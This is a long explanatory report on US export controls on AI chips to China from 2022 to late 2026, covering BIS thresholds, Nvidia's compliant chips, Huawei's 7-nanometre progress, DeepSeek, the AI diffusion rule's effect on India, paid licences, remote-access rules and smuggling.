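# Anil Sasi's reporting on US export controls on AI chips to China

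## Anil Sasi and the first round of controls, October 2022 to mid-2023

Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to limit China's access to the advanced chips that train and run artificial intelligence models, and to the machines that make those chips. Export controls forbid selling certain goods or technology abroad without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. BIS has revised the AI chip rules several times since, and people still argue over how much they slow China and how much they cost American companies. Indian commentators also ask whether the contest gives India an opportunity or shows what could one day happen to it.

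Anil Sasi is a business journalist at The Indian Express, an English-language Indian daily. Searches found no article on the controls under Sasi's byline, but they also returned none of the newspaper's web pages, so such articles may well exist. This report attributes unsigned pieces to the newspaper, and nothing below is Sasi's view.

### American rules for chips made in Taiwan

An AI accelerator is a chip built to do the arithmetic of AI models very fast. Hannah Dohmen, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Fortune (2023) that there is no completely agreed definition of an AI chip. Most accelerators are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which the American company Nvidia first sold for video games. Drawing a game scene and running a neural network both require huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions, most of which don't depend on one another's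 results. A GPU does thousands of them at once. An ordinary processor does far fewer at a time but is better at varied work.

Nvidia designs these chips and, as Business Standard explains, contract manufacturers make them to its specification. TSMC of Taiwan made the two accelerators at issue in the first round, the A100 (2020) and the H100 (2022). An A100 bound for a data centre in Beijing might therefore never have entered the United States.

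US law can cover chips made abroad through the foreign direct product rule. If a foreign factory makes an item using certain American technology or software, or equipment made with such technology, US export law treats the item as though it were made in the United States. TSMC's advanced factories depend on American design software and machines from American toolmakers, so their chips qualify. In October 2022 BIS wrote a version of the rule for advanced chips bound for China. It covers Chinese designs as well as American ones, because TSMC uses American tools to make both.

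The export controls work only because so few countries can produce the technology they restrict. *Where the Chips Fall*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a supply chain concentrated in the United States and a handful of allies, with chokepoints that China depended on.

### The letter of August 2022

The controls began in August 2022, some weeks before the public rule, when officials told Nvidia in a private letter that it now needed a licence to sell the A100 and H100 to China. According to The Wire China (2025), they wanted to act before Chinese companies could get H100s and while China's own chipmaking was still weak. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi had visited Taiwan on 2 August, and China had responded with missiles and warships around the island. A former official told the magazine that this reaction created an "enabling environment" for steps already well under way,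 but denied that the controls were a direct response to it.

Nvidia disclosed the requirement to investors in a filing on 31 August, which Gamers Nexus, a hardware-review outlet, includes in its timeline of the controls. The requirement covered mainland China and Hong Kong, and applied to both the chips and complete systems containing them. Nvidia's $5.9 billion sales forecast for that quarter included about $400 million, or roughly 7%, in possible sales to China that might now need a licence. It would lose those sales only if customers refused its other products and the government denied or delayed the licences.

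### The rules of 7 October 2022

The public rule put numbers where the letter had put product names. A chip needed a licence for China if it passed two tests together:

- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of each operation, came to 4,800 or more.
- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions.

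The first test multiplied speed by bit length because many chips run twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and the product is the same either way. BIS kept this product in later rules under the name total processing performance. The second test was aimed at clusters. Training a large model means splitting the work among hundreds or thousands of chips that must keep exchanging partial results, so slow links leave fast chips idle.

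The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 312 by the bit length gives 4,992, about 4% above the threshold. Its link runs at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly at the threshold. So BIS had set both thresholds just low enough to cover the A100, which was already two years old.

Within weeks, Nvidia responded with the A800, an A100 with its link speed cut to 400 gigabytes per second and its processing speed unchanged. A chip needed a licence only if it met both tests, so the slower link was enough to exempt the A800. The rule also covered chips that could be programmed to reach the limit, so Nvidia could not ship an A100 with a software setting that the buyer might later undo. The company said that nobody could program the A800 to exceed the limit. In 2023 it made the same change to the H100 and called the result the H800.

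| Chip | Speed × bit length (limit 4,800) | Link in GB/s (limit 600) | Caught by the October 2022 chip tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No |

The H800 was awkward for the rule's designers because it had more than three times the permitted arithmetic performance but could be sold legally in China because of its slower link. That link slowed large training runs somewhat. It had little or no effect on work that fits on one chip or a few, and clever programming could recover part of the lost speed in other work. BIS dropped the link test in October 2023, so it had evidently come to see the test as a mistake.

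The rule also did not hurt Nvidia much at first. Revenue for the quarter with the $400 million at risk was $5.93 billion, slightly above the forecast, and the company told investors that sales of alternative products in China had largely offset the effect of the restrictions. One quarter is thin evidence about long-run costs, but it does show that Nvidia lost far less than the amount at risk. It also suggests that the rule was a weak barrier, since Chinese customers were still buying accelerators.

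### Factories and people

The other half of the October package dealt with China's ability to make such chips itself, and it was harder to design around. BIS required a licence for any item under US export law, even fairly ordinary parts, if the seller knew it would help make chips at a Chinese factory working beyond certain technical limits. For logic chips, which do calculations, the limit was a process node of 16 or 14 nanometres or below. Process nodes are generations of chipmaking technology, and smaller numbers mean more advanced ones. The rule also covered any logic chip with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the silicon instead of lying flat. The memory limits were 18 nanometres or less for DRAM, a computer's working memory, and 128 layers or more for NAND flash, which stores data. BIS would by default deny licence requests for Chinese-owned factories past these limits.

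The rules also barred "US persons" from shipping, servicing or supporting equipment for those factories without a licence, even if the equipment had nothing American in it. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under US law, and anyone physically in the United States. The ban had an immediate effect because a chip factory's machines need constant attention from the supplier's engineers. Within days ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced lithography machines (which print circuit patterns on silicon), told its American staff to stop serving customers in China.

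The controls cost the toolmakers more than they cost Nvidia. Lam Research, an American supplier of chipmaking equipment, told investors that October to expect $2 billion to $2.5 billion less revenue in 2023. Lam had no equivalent of Nvidia's A800 to sell, which is some reason to think the equipment controls had a greater effect than the chip controls.

It also had a gap. ASML's Dutch staff and the Japanese toolmakers could largely keep supplying China, and each sale they made took business from an American rival without denying China the machine. Washington spent the winter persuading the Dutch and Japanese governments to follow. Japan's restrictions took effect in July 2023. The Netherlands published its own on 30 June, and they took effect that September, so Chinese factories had most of a year to buy equipment.

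### India's opening

On the same day, 30 June, The Indian Express published *India and the US-China chips war* (2023), an explainer on what the contest meant for India. A reposted copy shows no byline. The explainer begins with Prime Minister Narendra Modi's visit to Washington earlier that month and the technology partnership that resulted. A key part of the partnership was a resolve to spread the world's chip supply chain across more countries. According to the newspaper, the United States had discovered during the Covid-19 pandemic how much it depended on Asian suppliers, as its relations with Beijing worsened and military tension rose around Taiwan. The newspaper wrote that India could gain from this but would have to make up for starting two to four decades late.

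The partnership had been taking shape since January, when the two governments launched an initiative on critical technologies. They followed it with a memorandum on semiconductors on 10 March (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). Company money came with the June visit. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *China-India Brief #244* lists $825 million from the American memory-chip maker Micron and $400 million from the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials.

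"Delayed" slightly understates what had happened, because India had started once already. The state founded Semiconductor Complex Limited in 1976, and its plant at Mohali, in Punjab, made chips in the 1980s until a fire destroyed the production lines, according to Hindustan Times' *India made chips at a Mohali plant in 1980s* (2026). A government report on the industry in 2009 led to no coherent policy, according to the Lee Kuan Yew School's brief, and an incentive scheme for chipmakers came only in December 2021. In 2023, the Carnegie Endowment described India's capabilities in large-scale chip manufacturing as "almost nonexistent".

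The newspaper's caution seems better founded than its description of the deal as "hugely significant", at least for the chips that the controls targeted. Micron's plant was to test and package chips, not make them. The India Forum (2023) stressed this point, arguing that this was the one link in the chain that anyone could set up anywhere. That slightly undersells the work, since the same article grants that packaging is technical and demands precision. But a packaging plant for memory chips doesn't reduce Nvidia's dependence on TSMC or give India any accelerators. Ten days after the explainer appeared, the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn pulled out of a joint venture with the Indian group Vedanta that was supposed to make chips.

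India's semiconductor programme has since made slow progress. By September 2026, five of its 12 units were producing commercially, according to Hindustan Times' *PM says India-made chips have started reaching world* (2026).

Other Indian commentators drew a less comfortable lesson from the controls. A columnist in Business Standard wanted India to take over or invest in independent chip design and manufacturing firms abroad, but doubted that this would happen while the country's biggest businessmen preferred green energy. Arogyaswami Paulraj, an Indian-born engineer and emeritus professor at Stanford, told ThePrint that Indians made up about a fifth of the world's chip-design workforce, but he did not think this made the country safe. He said the first lesson of the American ban was that "we may be in the same position as China tomorrow", and recalled that the United States had once denied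 India nuclear technology.

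## The October 2023 rules, China's advances and the cap on chips for India

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote the chip rules on 17 October 2023, a year after the first set. The most obvious reason was Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips. Nvidia had shipped hundreds of thousands of them to China, according to SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) acknowledged that some chips outside the 2022 limits were nearly as good for training AI models as the restricted ones. It also cited reports that Chinese companies were buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China.

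The new rules covered more places as well as more chips. Nvidia now needed a licence to ship its best chips to countries such as Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, and to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. BIS would review licence applications for China with a presumption of denial and most others with a presumption of approval. The expansion did not affect India because it was in none of the country groups that the rule covered. Chinese companies could still rent access to the chips through cloud computing, on which BIS only asked the industry for comments.

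### Speed and density

As the National Law Review notes, BIS dropped the link-speed threshold from the chip test. The new test used two quantities. Total processing performance (TPP) is the old product of speed and bit length with a stricter definition:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length)

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula multiplies by 2 because manufacturers' data sheets count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so in practice TPP is the advertised speed times the bit length. If a chip handles several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest of the results. Manufacturers also advertise the higher speeds that some chips reach by skipping zeros, but BIS told exporters to ignore those.

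Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with non-planar transistors. BIS added it to stop buyers from combining several smaller chips to match the power of a restricted one. If Nvidia cut an H100, with a TPP of about 15,800, into quarters, each piece would have a TPP of about 3,950, which is under 4,800. But each piece would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be about 19, more than three times the limit.

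For chips sold for data centres, the thresholds were these:

| TPP | Performance density | Requirement for sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, normally denied |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, normally denied |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | Notice to BIS, which has 25 days to object |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Notice to BIS, which has 25 days to object |

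Chips for other uses were exempt if their TPP was below 4,800 and needed only the notice if it was above. This matters for gamers because Nvidia's list of newly affected products included the RTX 4090, a graphics card for home computers, alongside the A800 and H800. Wccftech's *US Government Restricts Exports of NVIDIA's China-Exclusive H800 & A800 AI GPUs* reproduces the list.

### The H20

Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, took the package as a message to chip designers not to "even bother" developing a powerful chip for China, because the rules would catch up with it. But on 9 November, eight days before the rules took full effect, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that Nvidia already had samples of three new chips for China, the most powerful of which was the H20.

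Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* gives its speed as 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 296 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Both give the same TPP:

148 × 16 = 296 × 8 = 2,368

That is 32 points, or 1.3%, below the 2,400 line. Because its TPP is above 1,600, the H20 also had to meet the density limit in the last row of the table. The full-size silicon die of the H100's generation measures 814 square millimetres, according to FPSBench's *GPU Comparison*. If the H20 uses that die, its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9, which is under the limit of 3.2. The H20 needed neither a licence nor a notice.

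The density test counts a chip's whole area, including disabled circuitry. Only 78 of the H20's possible 144 processor blocks work, but the disabled ones still take up area and so lower its measured density.

The H20 has 15% of the H100's power as measured by TPP, which makes it a poor chip for training large models. But running a finished model often depends more on memory speed, which TPP doesn't measure. To produce each new word, a chip has to read a large share of the model's stored numbers from memory, and it often spends longer waiting for them than calculating. The H20 had fast memory and, with the link test gone, the full 900-gigabyte link. Patel and colleagues put it more than 20% ahead of the H100 at running language models. The 2023 test therefore restricted training but hardly limited the running of finished models. Rhodium's warning came true in April 2025, when Washington stopped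 H20 sales, though it reversed that decision within months.

### Huawei's 7-nanometre chip

While BIS was still drafting the new rules, Huawei launched a phone that seemed to show the factory controls had failed. The Mate 60 Pro went on sale in late August 2023, during US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's visit to China. TechInsights, a firm that takes electronics apart to see how they were made, examined the phone's processor. Its report, *SMIC 7nm N+2 in Huawei Mate 60 Pro*, identified a 7-nanometre chip made by SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, with a second-generation process called N+2. The October 2022 rules were meant to keep Chinese factories from advancing past 16 or 14 nanometres.

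SMIC did it without extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which China cannot buy. James explains in *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* that the company used multiple patterning. The older machines can't print lines this close together in one pass, so the factory splits the pattern into several coarser ones and prints them in turn, aligning each with the last to within a few nanometres. Every extra pass takes time and adds another risk of ruining the chip.

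That September, SemiAnalysis published "US Sanctions Have Failed", an article by Dylan Patel, Afzal Ahmad and Myron Xie. Raimondo drew the opposite conclusion, telling CBS News that the chip showed the controls were working, because it was "years behind" American ones (Manners, 2024, *Huawei Mate 60 Pro processor made on SMIC 7nm N+2 process*).

Raimondo had a point about the gap. TSMC was making 7-nanometre chips in volume in 2018, which puts SMIC about five years behind. Huawei's next phone, the Pura 70, also supported her case. It launched in April 2024 with a newer processor made on the same N+2 process. A second phone on the same process is weak evidence of faster progress, though Evertiq's *New Huawei phones feature SMIC's newest 7nm chips* presents it as a sign that China's chipmaking was accelerating.

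SMIC has made only limited progress since then. Huawei's Mate 80 phones of late 2025 introduced SMIC's N+3 process, which is denser than N+2 but still short of the 5-nanometre processes that TSMC and Samsung had in 2020. Huawei's position in 2026 is less clear. In May, Business Standard reported on a design approach that Huawei calls the "Tau Scaling Law" and says could help it compete with TSMC and Intel. Better design can improve chips made with an old process, so this approach isn't evidence that Huawei has access to a new one.

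Phone chips are also easier to make than AI accelerators. A single defect can ruin a chip, and a bigger chip is more likely to contain one, so a factory that makes phone processors at a tolerable cost may still struggle with accelerators several times the size. SMIC does make Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator, using its 7-nanometre process. Patel and colleagues placed the 910B's performance between the A100 and the H100, and several large Chinese cloud companies were buying it. The accelerator matters more than the phone chip because it gave those companies an alternative to Nvidia.

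The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, records the argument that the controls encourage China to develop its own technology, but also notes that Chinese policy already sought self-reliance. On the whole, the Huawei case supports Raimondo's position. SMIC got past the 2022 limit and then spent about two years on one process, which is roughly what one would expect of a factory without the best lithography machines. However, this is evidence about the controls on machines, and only weak evidence about the controls on finished chips.

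### DeepSeek's H800s

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, is the usual test case for the export controls. Its models V3 and R1, released in December 2024 and January 2025, performed nearly as well as the best American models at a low reported cost. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value on 27 January 2025. NITI Aayog (2025), the Indian government's policy think tank, concluded that developers could build strong models with far fewer resources than people had thought necessary.

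The company reported that training V3 took 2,788,000 GPU-hours on H800s, where a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. At $2 per GPU-hour, the rate that CSIS's *DeepSeek* uses, that comes to about $5.6 million. TechRadar's *A look at the unbelievable Nvidia GPU that powers DeepSeek's AI global* puts the number of chips at 2,048, so the run would have taken about 57 days. People often mistook the $5.6 million for the cost of the whole project, but it covers only one successful run and excludes earlier experiments, salaries and the price of the chips.

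Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China from its launch in March 2023 until 23 October that year, when, according to a company filing, the US government brought the new licence requirement into force early for Nvidia's most powerful data-centre chips. DeepSeek's engineers programmed around the H800's slow link by reserving 20 of the 132 processor blocks on each chip for moving data, so that the rest could keep calculating. Their workaround is good evidence against the link test of October 2022, but much weaker evidence against the rules that replaced it, which came too late to keep H800s out of China.

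DeepSeek may have had better chips too. *Chinese AI firm DeepSeek reportedly using shell companies to try and evade*, from Tom's Hardware, relays a Reuters report citing a senior State Department official, who said that DeepSeek tried to use shell companies to evade the controls and obtained an unknown number of H100s after the ban. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. If the official is right, enforcement failed, but DeepSeek presumably can't do as well without the banned chips, since it went to such trouble to get them.

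The Takshashila Institution, a Bengaluru think tank, thinks DeepSeek settles whether the controls worked. *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* (2026), its paper on the subject, argues that they restricted leading-edge chips but "failed to restrict AI capability", and that the reasoning "deny chips, deny AI" has broken down. The paper sees some limited sense in restricting the best lithography machines but none in restricting chips. CSIS sees some merit in the claim that the controls failed to hold back China's AI industry, but rejects the claim that strong AI doesn't need large numbers of advanced chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also indicated that such chips matter when he said in 2024 that the ban on them was a bigger problem for the company than money.

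CSIS has the stronger argument. DeepSeek's H800s had more than three times the arithmetic power of the 2022 threshold, so the controls had not really denied it chips. China has not been cut off since then either, if Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) is right that researchers have found traces of Blackwell chips, a later and restricted generation, in Chinese models. Takshashila can fairly reply that a control is weak if it never fully denies anyone the chips, but that argument is about enforcement and leaves open what China could do with no advanced chips at all.

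### India in the second tier

The next round of controls reached India partly because China had been buying chips through other countries. On 13 January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration announced the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies were in the first tier and could buy advanced chips without a cap. India was in the second, with most of the world, and faced limits. China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes were in the third and could buy almost none.

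India belongs to the Quad, a security partnership with the United States, Japan and Australia, and was its only member outside the first tier. IMPRI, a research institute in New Delhi, attributes this to India's arms production with Russia. That may have been a factor, but it can't be the general rule for placing countries in the second tier, because Singapore, Switzerland and Poland were there too.

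Indian news outlets mostly reported the limit as 50,000 GPUs but disagreed on the period it covered. India Business & Trade's *US drops AI chip export rule, easing pressure on Indian cloud firms* gave it as an annual figure, while Mathew (2025), in *How US curbs on AI chip exports can hurt India*, correctly said it ran until 2027. The rule gave each second-tier country a total of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, enough for 50,000 H100s at about 15,800 TPP each. A country that bought newer, faster chips would get fewer of them.

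That was only the allowance for ordinary licences. The Takshashila Institution's *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000* (2025) pointed out that a company could also apply to become a "national validated end user", a buyer whose security the US government had checked. Each such company had its own, much higher limit. Counting the other ways to get computing power, India's position looked like this:

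| Route | Limit |
|---|---|
| Small orders, no licence needed | About 1,700 H100s per company per year |
| Ordinary licences | About 50,000 H100s for the country, 2025 to 2027 |
| Validated end user | 100,000 H100s per company in 2025, 270,000 in 2026 and 320,000 in 2027 |
| American cloud companies building in India | 7% of each company's AI computing power |
| Renting from data centres abroad | None |

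The limits for validated buyers were cumulative. Takshashila compared them with Colossus, the computing cluster of Elon Musk's company xAI, which was then the largest publicly known, with 100,000 H100s. One approved Indian company could in theory have built a cluster three times that size by 2027. If it bought Nvidia's newer B200 instead, which has more than twice the TPP, its 2025 limit would have been about 43,500 chips.

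Even through the small-order route, a company could import some $42 million worth of H100s a year without asking Washington, based on a Business Standard columnist's price of about $25,000 each. The Indian government's programme, the IndiaAI Mission, was planning to start with 10,000 GPUs.

Many in the industry were still unhappy. Ajai Chowdhry, a co-founder of the Indian computer company HCL, told Digital Terminal that the restriction "brings us back to the old licensing regime". At a Carnegie Endowment (2025) discussion in New Delhi that April, the main view was that the rule would hold back American companies' data centres in India and make it harder to develop models there. An executive from an American chip company expected India to pass 50,000 GPUs soon. Takshashila's arithmetic doesn't fully remove this worry, because its high ceiling depended on American officials approving each buyer,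 and no Indian company had yet been through the process.

The Trump administration withdrew the AI diffusion rule in May 2025, days before companies had to start complying on the 15th. The Takshashila Institution's *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India* says US officials withdrew it because they considered it too burdensome to enforce and damaging to relations with countries in its second tier. The think tank welcomed the repeal. It held that Indian companies could have obtained all the chips they needed under the rule, but it was concerned that the tiers would have steered future investment and talent away from India.

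At the same time, Washington tightened the controls on China, partly by warning against the use of Huawei's Ascend chips. India Business & Trade expected the warning to have little effect in India, and expected a new demand to track where American chips ended up to cause more difficulty.

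## Bans, paid licences and overseas data centres, April 2025 to December 2026

In April 2025, a month before withdrawing the AI diffusion rule, the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2023 limits. Because the H20 passed the published test, officials used a private letter, as they had in August 2022. On 9 April they told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory speed or link speed, neither of which the 2023 test measured. They said they were worried the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

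Nvidia disclosed the letter on 15 April and forecast a charge of $5.5 billion. Its shares fell almost 7% in after-hours trading, according to Fortune (2025). The new requirement also covered the MI308, a chip sold in China by AMD, Nvidia's main American rival. AMD expected a charge of up to $800 million.

The ban lasted three months. In mid-July Nvidia announced that Washington would let it resume H20 sales, and Washington told AMD the same about the MI308, as Wu recounts in *H20 Back in the Chinese Market*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained that the United States wanted Chinese developers to become dependent on American technology. In August both companies agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from these sales.

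Rhodium Group doubted that the plan could work. Its note *Back to the Future* calls the reversal an attempt to return to the policy in place before October 2022, and argues that keeping China dependent on American chips conflicts with Beijing's push for self-reliance. Events soon supported this view. Nvidia sold almost no H20s despite having permission to export them. Chinese regulators summoned the company over alleged back doors in the chip, which it denied, and by November the Chinese government was objecting to the chip's use, according to S&P Global (2025).

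### The H200 for a 25% payment

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to "approved customers" in China if the US government got 25% of the proceeds. Gulf News' *Why US Nvidia's chip sales to China is far more complicated* notes that Chinese buyers had mostly rejected the H20. The H200 was a better offer because its total processing performance (TPP) is about 15,800, the same as the H100's and nearly seven times the H20's, and its memory is faster than either chip's.

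The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the announcement into a rule in January 2026. Until then it had presumed that it would refuse a licence for any chip this powerful. Now it would consider applications case by case if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200's memory runs at 4,800. Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000 TPP and 8,000 gigabytes per second, is over both limits. The exporter also had to meet several conditions:

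- American customers could already buy the chip, and sales to China would not delay their orders.
- Shipments to China would come to no more than half of the computing power that the exporter had shipped to American customers in the same product.
- The buyer would screen its own customers, including those using the chips remotely.
- An independent laboratory in the United States would test the chips before they went to China.

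The laboratory test also helped collect the money. The US constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the administration put a 25% tariff on imports of these chips. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and chips bound for China incurred the tariff when they entered the United States for the newly required testing.

The 2026 rule was a large retreat from the original policy. The 2022 rule had set its limit just below the A100, and the 2026 rule allowed China to buy the H200, which has more than three times the A100's arithmetic power. Keeping China only one generation behind was not the stated aim of the original controls, though one possible defence of the change is that the H200 was by then a generation old.

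### Chinese companies outside China

Meanwhile, Chinese companies may have been able to buy better chips than the H200 for their foreign subsidiaries. The October 2023 rules required a licence for sales to any company headquartered in China, wherever it took delivery. The AI diffusion rule replaced much of that system with a worldwide licence requirement, but in May 2025 BIS said it would not enforce the diffusion rule. That left it unclear which older requirements still applied.

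BIS closed the gap with guidance on 31 May 2026. CEO Insights India's *US Moves to Block Nvidia AI Chip Sales to Chinese Firms Overseas* reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips and their successors, Rubin, may have been reaching Chinese subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia for nearly a year, but it gives no count of the chips.

The guidance covered buying chips, but Chinese companies could still rent them. BIS had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Malaysian company could therefore buy Nvidia's best chips and rent them to a customer in Beijing without sending them to China.

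BIS released a rule against this on 16 November 2026, effective three days later. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the data centre takes on such customers later. Those already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

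"Significant" means a total of more than 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H100s (at 15,800 TPP each) or 330 B200s. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. Their total was about 32 million, well over the threshold. But 760 chips could do the same 2,788,000 GPU-hours of work in about five months instead of two. The threshold slows a project of that size and would be a much greater obstacle to the far larger training runs that leading American companies now do.

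The limit applies to a single data centre or to a group of "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as facilities networked to work as one. This should stop a customer from splitting one training run across several sites, because the sites would have to be linked. It seems less likely to stop a company from running finished models at many separate sites, since each copy of a model can work alone. The law firm, which advises companies on such rules, suggests that industry consider sending BIS comments on the threshold and how to add up sites.

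Commercial recommendation systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show a user, are also exempt. BIS considers them less dangerous. The exemption could be hard to enforce because chips used for recommendations can later be used to train a language model.

A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. BIS can add countries to the list, and it threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter export rules.

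Unusually, BIS announced that it had not written the rule itself. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." One possible explanation is that Lutnick, whose department includes BIS, had repeatedly delayed controls on companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, as Hindustan Times' *Howard Lutnick stalled Trump's Nvidia chip crackdown on China despite repeated orders* (2026) had reported four days earlier.

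Ten days after the rule came out, Gupta (2026) relayed a report that Nvidia had stopped shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia (*Nvidia halts chip shipments to four Southeast Asian countries*). Dell and Supermicro, which build Nvidia's chips into servers, had told buyers there that Nvidia would not let their orders ship. The rule permits sales with a licence, so a complete halt goes further than the rule requires, at least once licences start being granted.

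### The cost to American companies

Nvidia's charge for the H20 came to $4.5 billion, $1 billion less than it had forecast, because it could reuse some of the materials. Nvidia also said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion worth of H20s that quarter and would lose about $8 billion in sales in the next one. AMD estimated its lost revenue for 2025 at about $1.5 billion.

Nvidia's reports to investors show how its sales of AI chips to China changed:

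| Quarter ending | Total revenue | AI chips for China | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $44.1 billion | $4.6 billion (H20) | 10% |
| July 2025 | $46.7 billion | No H20 sales | 0% |
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion | About $50 million (H20) | 0.1% |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $2.4 billion (licensed Hopper products) | 2% |
| January 2027 (forecast) | $130 billion | None | 0% |

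The Hopper generation includes the H100, H200 and H20. The $2.4 billion figure comes from Hindustan Times' *Nvidia 'no longer' shipping Hopper data centre AI chips to China* (2026), which adds that Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, did not explain why the shipments had ended. The amount was small for Nvidia, but if most of it was spent on H200s at an assumed $30,000 each, Chinese customers got about 80,000 chips in three months, nearly 40 times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3.

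Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, and argued that the controls had spurred Chinese competitors. The case against the controls is that American companies lose money they could have spent on research, and that Huawei gains customers whose programmers then learn to write for its chips instead of Nvidia's.

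The first part looks weak now. Nvidia doubled its revenue in a year with China contributing very little. In a single quarter it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, almost 12 times its Chinese chip sales in the same period, which a company short of research money would not do. Wraight (2026) reports in *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn* that the company's forecast of $130 billion for the next quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre processors in China. But Nvidia issued that forecast before the reported halt in Southeast Asia, so it doesn't show what the halt might cost.

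Demand elsewhere makes up for lost Chinese sales only when other customers want the same chip. Nvidia can sell an H200 to an American cloud company if it can't sell it to China, but it made the weaker H20 just for the Chinese market and had to write off billions of dollars' worth when that market suddenly closed. Much of the $4.5 billion charge therefore came from changing the rules without warning, and a stricter but stable rule might have cost Nvidia less.

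The argument about Huawei is harder to dismiss. A Chinese cloud company that can't count on Nvidia has good reason to adapt its software to Huawei's chips, and may not switch back. But unrestricted sales would not necessarily prevent the switch to Huawei, since Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 even when they were legal. Washington's reversals probably also helped Huawei by making Nvidia look like an unreliable supplier.

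### Smuggling, renting and copying

In December 2026, Huang told the US Senate that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Admits Computers With Company's Chips Are Being Smuggled* (Sruti, 2026). In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion. His admission is the best single piece of evidence on smuggling, and it is more credible because it went against Nvidia's interests, but it doesn't show how many chips reached China.

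US officials suspect Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, of diverting Nvidia chips to China, Stan reports.

Some of the routes start in the United States. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia sells advanced AI chips to US firms owned by Chinese companies* (2026) reports that CBS News found records showing that Chinese-owned companies there had bought advanced Nvidia chips and leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia. A sale inside the United States is generally not an export, so the initial purchases would need no licence. Experts told CBS that the long chains of ownership made it even harder to tell how many of the chips had reached China.

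In November, Outlook India reported that researchers had found traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models. This is good evidence that Chinese developers got access to the chips despite the export controls, but poor evidence that anyone broke the rules, because the developers could have rented the chips abroad. Renting was lawful under BIS's own opinions until November, and a model trained on Blackwell chips in a Malaysian data centre would presumably carry the same traces as one trained on smuggled chips in Shenzhen.

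Chinese companies can also make up for a shortage of chips through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer sends many questions to, say, an American model, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. This saves some of the computing and much of the trial and error that went into the original. Export controls on chips don't prevent it, because the developer needs only access to the American model. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use.

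If distillation accounts for much of the progress of Chinese models, that progress is weaker evidence against the chip controls than their critics suppose, because part of it rests on American computing power. The controls would also protect less than Washington hoped. A company with a distilled model still needs chips to run it for its users.

### India and the cost of uncertainty

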